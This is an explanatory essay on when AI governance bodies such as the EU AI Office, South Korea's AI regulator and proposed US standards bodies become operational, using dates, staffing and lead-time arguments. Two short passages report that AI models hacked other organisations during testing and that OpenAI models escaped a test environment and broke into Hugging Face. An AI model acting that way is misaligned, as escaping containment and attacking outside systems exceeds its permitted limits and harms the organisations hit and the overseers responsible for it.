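# When does an AI governance institution count as operational?

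## Why it matters when an institution counts as operational

AI governance institutions are the laws and public bodies through which governments try to control how companies develop and use artificial intelligence. One is the European Union's AI Act, a single regulation that covers many kinds of AI, from recruitment software to the large models behind chatbots. Two dates could count as its beginning. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). But the Commission, the EU's executive, could not fine the developer of a large model until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains.

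Other dates are also candidates. The duties on providers of general-purpose AI models (the Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task) applied from 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines, according to ai-act-law.eu's unofficial online copy, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* gives that day as the date the Act itself came into force, a year later than the Commission's date. In September 2026 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (AFP, cited in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Even then, rules for many high-risk systems were not due to apply until December 2027.

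In the year before it gained the power to fine, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, was already receiving information from developers and discussing compliance with them. The Commission therefore told companies that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It is unclear whether the office was operational in, say, March 2026, when its staff were talking to developers about the risks of their models but could not yet punish a developer who ignored them.

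### The lead-time argument

These dates matter to lawyers and companies, and also to a more general argument about when governments should prepare for AI. Suppose that from date T onward, people need a working institution to keep the danger from AI in check, and that the institution takes time L to build. Then somebody must start building it by T − L. As an invented example with T at 2035, governments needed to start by 2025 if L is ten years, but can wait until 2032 if L is three years.

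The lead time, L, is the time from a stated starting event to a stated endpoint, so it has no value until someone names both. The endpoint is a milestone, meaning a datable event in the building of an institution. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Counting from then, L is a little over three years if the endpoint is entry into force and a little over five if it is the power to fine. The choice of starting event matters just as much. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on the Act in December 2023, only about eight months before it entered into force. Two people could accept all of these dates and still differ by years about how long the EU takes to build an AI regulator.

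The argument requires the institution to do something about the danger at T, which limits the choice of endpoint for L. An estimate that ends at the wrong event may be accurate, but it doesn't measure what the argument needs. If the worry is that a company will release a model it ought to withhold, someone must be able to stop the release, and a law without usable powers is not enough. If the worry is that ministers don't know what the newest models can do, a small team of testers might be enough, and they could be at work long before anyone can issue a fine.

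An institution begun at date s is ready in time if s + L falls no later than T. Nobody knows T, so a government can only estimate the probability of being ready in time, P(T ≥ s + L). Suppose two analysts agree about everything except the endpoint, and one gets a lead time of three years and the other five. Their estimates will differ by the probability that danger arrives between three and five years after the start. If they think that is almost impossible, their dispute about endpoints has no practical consequence. If they give it a 20 per cent chance, the choice of endpoint changes the estimate by 20 percentage points.

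### The case for building in advance

In a 2015 essay for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Even if we can’t lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something*, Robert Wiblin gave an early version of the argument for starting before the danger is visible. The essay replies to people who think it is too early to act on global catastrophic risks from technologies that do not exist yet. Wiblin agrees that people closer to the time will know better what form a technology takes, how to make it safer and whom they need to persuade, and that an hour of work probably becomes more valuable near a critical juncture. He also accepts that nobody in the 1920s could have done much directly about nuclear weapons policy.

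Wiblin argues that people in the 1920s could have done "capacity and institution building". This includes training security experts and researchers, developing the contacts and credibility to change policy quickly, improving forecasting inside governments, strengthening controls on weapons proliferation, and building well-run organisations to do all of this. Wiblin thinks this work takes decades. The essay's example is a memo that arrives in 2050 with a warning that smarter-than-human AI is at most five years away. It would then be too late to begin because, in the notation above, T is five years off and L is several times that.

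The example is persuasive about people but less so about laws. If a government started the day the memo arrived and moved at the AI Act's pace from proposal onwards, it would have a statute in force with more than a year to spare, but it would gain the power to fine developers a few months too late. So whether the memo comes too late for a regulator depends on the endpoint, which the essay doesn't specify. In Wiblin's defence, the Commission that proposed the Act already existed, with its officials and legal procedures, and counting from April 2021 leaves out the time it took to build them. "Decades" may be right for that underlying capacity. But the essay gives no measured durations, and some items on its list, such as better international relations, have no natural finishing date.

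A year earlier, the philosopher Toby Ord had distinguished the considerations in more detail in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. (Existential risks are threats of human extinction or of comparably permanent disaster.) Ord's reason for delay is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, and the more likely early work is to be wasted. He also gives several reasons for starting early. Correcting a mistaken course brings benefits for longer if it is done sooner, as does improving an organisation's abilities or attracting more people and money. Some tasks also have "serial depth" because each stage must end before the next can begin, as with the storeys of a skyscraper.

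Serial depth is the consideration most relevant to institution building, since a regulator cannot use a power before a legislature grants it. Ord was also least certain about it, because examples from the business literature suggested a timescale of a couple of years at most, far short of Wiblin's decades. Ord advised building general-purpose resources early and leaving most threat-specific work until later. For governments, this would seem to favour training staff over fixing technical details in law. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes some rules that use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models need closer supervision. Developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which may make those thresholds a poorer guide.

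Uncertainty about T adds a further reason to start early, and Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put it into a simple model. It compares an extra unit of safety work aimed at AI that arrives soon, within twenty years, with a unit aimed at AI that arrives later, in the fifty years after that. Extra work on a problem yields less the more work others will do on it, and a problem that arrives later will receive more work in total. The ratio of values is then

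v(soon) / v(later) = p(soon) / p(later) × n(soon) / n(later) × r(later) / r(soon)

where p is the probability of each scenario, n measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work that each problem will receive before its deadline. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work on the early scenario came out about three times as valuable, even though the estimators thought early arrival much less likely.

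A second model, in which work done today attracts more work in future, favours the later scenario instead. Its ratio is p(soon) / p(later) multiplied by the ratio of past work on the two problems. The median for past work was 3, which gives a product of 0.66. Cotton-Barratt called both models crude and expected the truth to lie between them. The result depends heavily on the probabilities. With the other medians unchanged, the second model also favours the early scenario once early arrival is more than a third as likely as late arrival. Both models concern research effort, and applying them to regulators requires an uncertain assumption, but the main point still holds that a government that plans only for the most likely T will be unprepared in the scenarios that leave no time to catch up.

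### The case for waiting

Someone who doubts that AI will soon be very capable can accept the formula and draw the opposite conclusion. T − L is well in the future if T is distant or L is short. A sceptic who expects no dangerous AI before 2060 can allow institutions twenty years and still see no hurry, and a person with no view about T may think that governments build quickly once they are frightened. In both cases waiting does little harm, and rules written later can rest on better evidence. One reason to think there is time is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's claim, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that the use of AI in safety-critical areas lags decades behind its invention. However, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also say, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), that institutions need serious reform.

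Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. They are not optimistic that L will be short, because major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best models improve markedly from month to month.

A different reply to the sceptic concerns the cost of being late rather than T or L. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes this argument about risks that spread quickly through connected systems, such as a failure in an AI system that helps to run critical infrastructure. For these risks, the costs of delay tend to multiply while the costs of early precautions only add up, so delay can be "orders of magnitude costlier". Suppose that being late costs a hundred times as much as preparing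 early, and that early preparation would have prevented the loss. Then waiting is the better choice only if the chance of being late is below one in a hundred. This supports early action only where the risk behaves this way, which the paper claims for certain cases and not for AI in general. It also makes the length of L more important, since the chance of being late depends on it.

### The seven milestones

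Most claims about how long an AI institution took to build stop at one of seven events.

- Announcement is the day a government says publicly that it will create the institution.
- Enactment is the day a legislature, or whoever else has the authority, formally adopts the law.
- Entry into force is the date on which a law begins to exist as binding law, even if none of its duties apply yet.
- Staffing is the point at which the institution has people of its own in post to do its work.
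- First guidance is the first document in which the institution tells companies or other bodies how to meet a rule or follow good practice.
- First evaluation is the institution's first test of an AI model.
- First enforcement is the first use of a legal power against a particular company.

Several of these can be dated only after deciding what counts as reaching them. Staffing could mean the first employee or enough employees to do the job. First enforcement might mean a fine or something much milder, such as a formal request for information. The AI Office sent its first such requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, as Andreas Mätzler reported that December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The list follows a common order, but governments don't have to follow it. They can hire testers before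 they pass any law, and many never pass one.

Early milestones seem to be easier to reach than later ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares countries' readiness to govern the most advanced AI, finds that they have made the most progress on institutions and organisation, and are weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. A country can score well for having an institution even if that institution has limited ability to do this work.

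### Kinds of institution

People disagree about dates partly because "institution" covers different kinds of things. A statute is a text that can be announced, enacted and brought into force, but it has no staff to test models and depends on others for everything after it takes effect.

A regulator, meaning a body with legal powers over companies, can in principle reach all seven milestones if the enactment and entry into force of its underlying law count as its own. One statute may need many regulators. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) divides responsibility for some of the AI Act's rules between the AI Office, national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which covers the EU's own bodies. It adds that effective enforcement will depend on member states properly designating their authorities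 and giving them enough resources. The Act could therefore be operational for a developer of large models, which the AI Office supervises, but barely operational for a company whose national regulator has no staff.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, usually without power to order or fine anyone. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies that focus on safety evaluations and have no regulatory powers. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. A government can set up an institute without a statute, so enactment and entry into force may never happen, and an institute with no powers will never reach first enforcement. First evaluation is a fairer endpoint for such an institute, because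 if only first enforcement counted, it could never be called operational, however many models it tested.

Standards bodies write the technical specifications that turn a general duty, such as managing risk, into something an engineer can check. They don't fine companies, and they usually don't test models. The milestone that matters for them is a finished standard, which is a form of first guidance. Their delays can hold up everyone else. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on whether the standards and the arrangements for checking conformity were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

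Advisory panels need the fewest steps to become operational, since they require only members, a meeting and some advice. The AI Act's Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office and the national authorities. It had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began in August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force.

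## Announcement, enactment, entry into force and application

Legal milestones are usually the easiest to date, because a press release or an official gazette records the exact day. It is harder to establish what changes on each of those days, and sometimes almost nothing changes.

### Plans for an American standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called on the United States to create a Frontier AI Standards Body to test the most capable ("frontier") models. He wanted it to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American brokers under a federal agency's supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and the body would look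 for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. If the tests worked well, passing them would become a condition of release in the US. Hassabis hoped the body would be operational "before year-end".

Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration and the heads of other AI companies before the proposal, and within a week of it, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering something similar. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy noted in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that nobody had settled how to finance the body, whether developers would have to give it access to their models, or how it should classify findings that bear on national security. They didn't think these gaps justified delay, but they warned that a badly designed body might need rebuilding after its first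 crisis.

A draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for AI companies stalled after officials circulated it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and adds that the White House wanted Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, mentions rival plans from Bernie Sanders, who called for a new cabinet agency, and John Thune, who called for an office that could block a model's release. Gadinis also quotes a post by President Trump saying that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

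By late September the three companies were planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They intended to run it without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It had no confirmed leader, and the organisers had not yet approached some of their candidates. 李 reports that the companies were still debating whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's existing testing centre.

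On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed an institution that would answer to the US government and could eventually keep a model off the American market. SAFA, as the companies planned it in September, would have no government backing, so even if it opens on schedule, it would be a mistake to call it the body he proposed or to date it from July. His proposal also does not count as an announcement in the sense of the first milestone, because he runs a company and cannot commit the United States to anything. It is good evidence that some powerful people wanted a standards body in 2026, but weak evidence that anyone will build one, and weaker evidence still of what that body will be able to do.

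### How the AI Act became law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal placed no duties on anyone, but it opened a formal procedure in which the European Parliament and the Council could amend the text and had to approve it. Their negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. Companies could then see roughly what the law would require of them, although either institution could still have rejected it. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May.

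The presidents of the European Parliament and the Council signed the AI Act on 13 June 2024, and the EU published it in its Official Journal on 12 July. Publication determined the date of entry into force, which was the twentieth day afterwards, 1 August 2024.

Enactment alone therefore has at least three possible dates. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* puts the passage of the EU's AI Act in March 2024, the month of Parliament's vote, while the Act's official title carries the date of signature, 13 June. The Council's approval on 21 May seems the best choice because it was the last vote the Act had to pass. The law firm Garrigues dates a later amendment the same way in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, treating the Council's decision as the "final adoption". All three dates fall within one spring, so the choice makes little difference to an estimate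 in years.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but no company had to do anything differently that day. Entry into force did have some effects within the EU institutions, for example by starting the five-year period in which the Commission may adopt certain supplementary rules. The Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state, so national parliaments did not have to write its duties into their own law first. Member states still needed authorities to enforce many of those duties.

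### When the AI Act's duties apply

Most of what matters to companies happens on the dates of application. The EU set the original dates in the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), and changed several of them in July 2026 through the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Current date | What begins to apply | Original date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions on certain AI practices | Same |
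| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose AI models | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None (added in 2026) |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of output from generative systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
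| 2 August 2027 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | Same |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as employment and education | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 |

A duty can apply before anyone can punish a breach of it. The EU AI Act's first prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, but its chapter on penalties did not apply until 2 August that year, so for six months a company could break the prohibitions without risking a fine under the Act. Developers of general-purpose models then had duties under the Act for a year before they could be fined for breaching them.

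The European Commission says that during one of these intervals, the year before its powers began, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models had signed a voluntary code of practice and were putting it into effect. This is some evidence that duties change behaviour without penalties, but it is not very strong, because the companies knew the exact day penalties would begin and the Commission is describing the success of its own policy.

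The date also depends on when a model reached the market. Providers of models that did so before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. In December 2026, the AI Office can therefore enforce the Act's duties for a model released in September 2025 but generally not for one released in June 2025, even though it has the same staff and legal powers in both cases.

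For the argument about preparing in time, the most important legal date so far is 2 August 2026. From that day the AI Office could demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it could ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it could impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It could not require developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model. For anyone who thinks governments need to approve dangerous models in advance, the EU has not yet enacted the necessary institution, whichever of the AI Act's dates they use.

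A duty can change even after it starts to apply. Since 2 February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff had enough understanding of AI. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures to support that understanding, and stated that companies need not guarantee any particular level of it. European Union lawmakers said the stricter version did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones in particular.

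### How the high-risk dates moved

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the Commission would confirm that companies had the standards or guidance they needed to comply. The high-risk rules would apply six months later to systems in the listed areas and twelve months later to those in regulated products. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that without this confirmation, the rules would still apply on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

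Under this design, no company could have known far in advance when it had to comply. Members of Parliament preferred fixed dates for predictability, and adopted that position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law uses the Commission's two latest possible dates as fixed dates, which gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start if the standards arrived early.

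The amendment delaying the rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, their presidents signed it on 8 July, and the EU published it on 24 July. To meet the August deadline, lawmakers had it enter into force on the third day after publication. Until then, the binding text still said the rules would apply from 2 August, so a company that had prepared for that date was following the law as it stood, even though the delay came in time.

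The date of application in a statute can change before it arrives. A list of AI institutions compiled in 2025 that gave August 2026 as the start of the EU's high-risk regime would have matched the law at the time but turned out to be wrong. The AI Act's original dates did hold for the first prohibitions, the duties on new general-purpose models and the powers over those models' providers. According to lawmakers, the high-risk rules differed because they relied on technical standards and national authorities, and both were late. This suggests that a scheduled date deserves less confidence when other bodies must finish their work first.

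The new dates are also forecasts, and lawmakers appear to know it. In the Omnibus, they urge the Commission to have its supporting measures ready in time "to avoid further delays". Not every high-risk system will have to comply when the dates arrive. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A manufacturer could therefore put a product on the market in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting those requirements. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

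### Duties without fines in South Korea

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act covers "high-impact" AI, transparency about generative AI, and the safety of high-performance models. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called the safety provisions a world first for national law. If entry into force and application are the only tests, South Korea had a comprehensive AI law in operation before most of the EU's duties applied.

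When critics asked for a moratorium on the regulatory provisions of South Korea's AI Act, the government refused and offered a grace period on fines instead (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*). The grace period may be closer to a moratorium than it sounds. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes documents in which the Ministry of Science and ICT, which implements the law, described the intended result as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

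The grace period covers not only fines but also fact-finding investigations, which the ministry defers except in exceptional cases, according to the US International Trade Administration's advice to exporters. The ministry promised at least one year, so the period is still running in December 2026 and will end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. It may be extended, and IAPP's article, written before the Act took effect, predicted that it would last several years. The ministry also planned a task force from February 2026 to look for improvements to the Act, according to Chambers' *Recent regulatory trends in AI industry*, so some of the rules may change before routine fines begin.

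Before August 2026, the European Commission could not fine the provider of a general-purpose model, however serious the case. The South Korean ministry has powers but has promised to use them only in exceptional circumstances. If a developer had caused a disaster in the spring of 2026, South Korea might have been able to act under its AI law sooner than the EU could have acted under the AI Act. The importance of this difference depends on what the ministry would treat as exceptional and on the size of the penalties. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* gives a maximum penalty of 30 million won, about $20,400, for failing to label generative AI, which is unlikely to deter a large developer.

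### Working without the legal milestones

An institution can also do much of its work when the law behind it has never entered into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. According to KNDC, Kazakhstan's national data centre for the treaty, 187 countries have signed it and 178 have ratified it, but it cannot enter into force until all 44 states on a particular list ratify it, and nine of them have not. If entry into force were the test, the treaty's institution would still not exist thirty years later.

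Its monitoring network does exist. It is planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, which monitor the ground, oceans and air for explosions and sample the atmosphere for radioactive material. By 30 June 2025 the treaty's organisation had installed 301 of the stations and certified 292 of them, according to CTBTO (2025). The network characterised all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, according to the encyclopaedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. National tsunami warning centres can also receive its data in near-real time, according to CTBTO (2026).

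The signatories managed this by giving the work to a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, which is meant to have the verification system fully operational on the day the treaty enters into force, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Nobody can test a global network without running it, so preparing for the treaty and monitoring nuclear tests became largely the same activity. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but states cannot demand one until it enters into force. Until then, the organisation can report signs of a nuclear explosion but cannot send inspectors to the suspected site to determine whether one took place.

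This supports the idea that a government worried mainly about its own ignorance could set up useful testing before it passes a law. But AI is a harder case in one respect. Seismic waves cross borders whether or not the country that caused them cooperates, whereas an outside body usually needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies currently grant this access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. An AI testing body without legal powers therefore depends more on goodwill than the nuclear monitors do.

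Accounting offers a precedent closer to SAFA. Gadinis recounts that professional bodies founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in London in 1973 without government backing, and that more than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards that grew out of its work. Gadinis, who thinks AI needs an independent standards board and auditors more than it needs a federal agency, takes this as a model. A regulator with legal powers also influenced the outcome. The committee remained what Gadinis calls "a club" until the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. A standard-setting board independent of the industry took over only in 2001.

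## Staff, leadership and money, and how they are lost

A law can give an institution its powers in a single day, but staff and money arrive gradually, and the institution can lose either while the law stays the same.

### What can be counted

The appointment of a head is easy to date, but "head" can mean either the director or the person who runs the technical work. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a briefing from the think tank Centre for Future Generations published around September 2024, compared how quickly new AI bodies filled their senior technical posts after announcing their senior leaders. The American AI Safety Institute hired Paul Christiano as head of AI safety within 74 days. After more than 104 days, the EU's AI Office had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist. Counting from the day each body had funding and a public announcement would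 put the AI Office a further 40 days behind the American institute.

Budgets are harder to compare, because governments announce them in different forms. According to the same briefing, Britain's institute began with £100 million and a promise of steady annual funding until 2030. The AI Office had €46.5 million for setup, which the Commission moved from existing budgets, and the American institute had $10 million for a single year. These are also approved sums, which show only what an institution may spend. A testing body spends much of its money on salaries, so one that cannot fill its posts will probably underspend, and its approved budget will make it look more capable than it is.

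News reports often don't distinguish between planned posts and people already hired. On 31 July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was "now expanding" the AI Office with 38 more people to monitor companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, written the same week, describes what seems to be the same recruitment as about 40 positions that the Commission expected to become available during 2027. If so, few or none of these people were at work when the office's enforcement powers began two days later. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports 53 planned posts, under a plan that also includes running a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under supervision.

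For some purposes, what staff can do matters more than how many there are. Britain's institute (now called the AI Security Institute) said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The number of technical staff is a better guide to how many models it could test, since lawyers cannot run a test for dangerous biological knowledge. But a regulator also needs lawyers and investigators, so a high technical share is not always a good sign.

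Another test is whether the institution has a working unit for the function in question. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. The units for regulation and compliance and for AI safety do most of the work relevant to controlling dangerous models. The other four cover robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI "for societal good". The size of the whole office therefore overstates the EU's capacity to supervise OpenAI, because it includes people who promote the use of AI in hospitals.

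### Initial and full operating capability

Armed forces have a similar problem when they buy equipment, because a new system arrives in batches and its crews need training. American defence procurement therefore uses two milestones. A system reaches *initial operating capability* when some of the units due to receive it have done so and can use and maintain it. It reaches *full operating capability* when this is true of all of them. Officials define the exact criteria for each system in advance. The terms also work for organisations made up mainly of people. The 133 teams in US Cyber Command's Cyber Mission Force reached initial capability in October 2016 and full capability in May 2018.

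For a regulator, initial operating capability could mean having the people, powers and money to carry one real case from start to finish. In model evaluation, it would have to obtain a model, test it competently and act on the result. Full operating capability would mean doing this for every company it supervises, even when several cases arrive together. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within days of each other that their models had hacked other organisations during testing.

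A lead time should run until the institution has whichever of these capabilities it needs to handle the danger. If only one or two companies could build a dangerous model, initial capability might be enough. If a dozen could, a regulator that can handle only one case at a time will fall behind. Somebody should write down the criteria for being operational before the institution opens. Otherwise a minister can declare it operational on the day it opens, and critics can always dispute that by pointing to something it can't yet do.

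### The AI Office

The AI Office is older than the AI Act, the law it enforces. The Commission founded it by a decision of 24 January 2024 because it saw a need for a dedicated EU-level body before the Act entered into force, according to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The decision took effect on 21 February, and the office's new units and appointments followed on 16 June, according to the encyclopaedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office*. Much of this was a reorganisation inside DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. Reorganising is fast because the staff are already employed, but many of them also have other work to do.

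According to Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, the office had about 85 staff by the end of 2024, and only about 30 of them were working on the AI Act. He wanted more than 200 people working on the Act during 2025. He was campaigning for a bigger office, so he had a reason to stress the smaller number, but his total is consistent with later totals.

In autumn 2025, a few weeks after the duties on general-purpose models began to apply, the AI Office had more than 125 staff but still no head of its safety unit or lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. Transformer gives several reasons for the delay. Recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and the office faced informal pressure to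 balance 27 nationalities. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The British institute could pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality. At least two of the AI Office's staff had moved there that year.

A larger budget would not easily remove some of these causes. Even if the Commission advertised 200 posts, it would be recruiting from a pool of European AI specialists that Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, described to Transformer as "very small". By the end of July 2026, more than two years after the office's units took effect, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as chief scientific adviser.

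Sources give several figures for the size of the office when it gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Earlier that year, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36. The New York Times gave about 40 for the safety unit, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Politis counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units combined.

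Stan and Virkkunen probably mean the same unit. A few arrivals or departures, or a different way of counting temporary staff, could explain the gap between 36 and "over 40". That leaves around 30 to 35 people in the compliance unit. About half of the AI Office therefore works in the two units closest to enforcement, and about a quarter in the one that tests models.

Whether that is enough depends on what the office has to do. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare reports. Thirty-six is less than a quarter of that, but supervision takes lawyers as well as testers, so the two units' combined 71, or 44 per cent, is probably a fairer comparison. If the Commission fills all of its 40 or so new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people by the end of 2027.

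The recommendation is one organisation's judgement about what the work requires, and no one has shown that a regulator needs 160 people rather than 110 to succeed. There are still good reasons to think the office is small for its task. According to Lawfare, the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. Few outside experts could evaluate the most advanced models for the AI Office. The 2026 amendments also gave the office more to supervise, including AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

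More staff cannot make up for gaps in the law, though. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it was unclear how far the AI Act applied, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

By the defence standard, the AI Office had probably reached initial operating capability for requesting information by late August 2026, when it sent its first formal requests. Its capability to evaluate models is less clear. It had a technical unit and a legal right of access, but the best evidence would be a completed evaluation. The office could reach full capability around the end of 2027, judged by the Commission's hiring plan, though it may take until 2030 to meet Pour Demain's recommendation.

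### National authorities in the EU

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules for AI systems, as opposed to general-purpose models. Each member state had to designate at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A *notifying authority* chooses and approves the independent organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. A *market surveillance authority* checks systems already on the market, and can demand documents, evaluate a system and impose fines. It also acts as the country's single point of contact.

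Most member states missed the deadline or failed to show that they had met it. In March 2026 the Commission's public list contained single points of contact for eight of the 27, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. Some of the other nineteen governments may have chosen an authority while their parliaments were still debating the law that would give it powers, or may have been slow to tell the Commission. A country on the list may have named an existing agency without giving it staff to do the work. The list is therefore good evidence of late paperwork but weaker evidence of whether a country can enforce the Act.

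The delay matters most where one step has to wait for another. Until a notifying authority exists, nobody can approve the organisations that assess high-risk systems, and until those organisations are approved, a company that needs an outside assessment can't get one. This is an example of Ord's serial depth, and it is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. They did not postpone the prohibitions, but in a country with no functioning market surveillance authority, a company that broke them had little to fear from a national regulator.

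It is also unclear whether the EU as a whole should count as having national authorities when the first member state designates one, when most have, or when all 27 have. A company that sells only in a well-prepared country is supervised from the first of these dates. But the AI Act creates a single market, so a system that enters through the least prepared country can be sold in all the others. For anyone worried about that route, the last designation matters most. It had not happened by March 2026, more than a year and a half after the Act entered into force.

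### The American centre

The United States reached its early milestones faster than the EU. In November 2023 it announced its AI Safety Institute, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute had a director by February 2024 and Christiano in charge of AI safety by April, and it tested a model jointly with its British counterpart by the end of 2024. If the institute is counted as operational from the appointment of its first director, its lead time was about three months.

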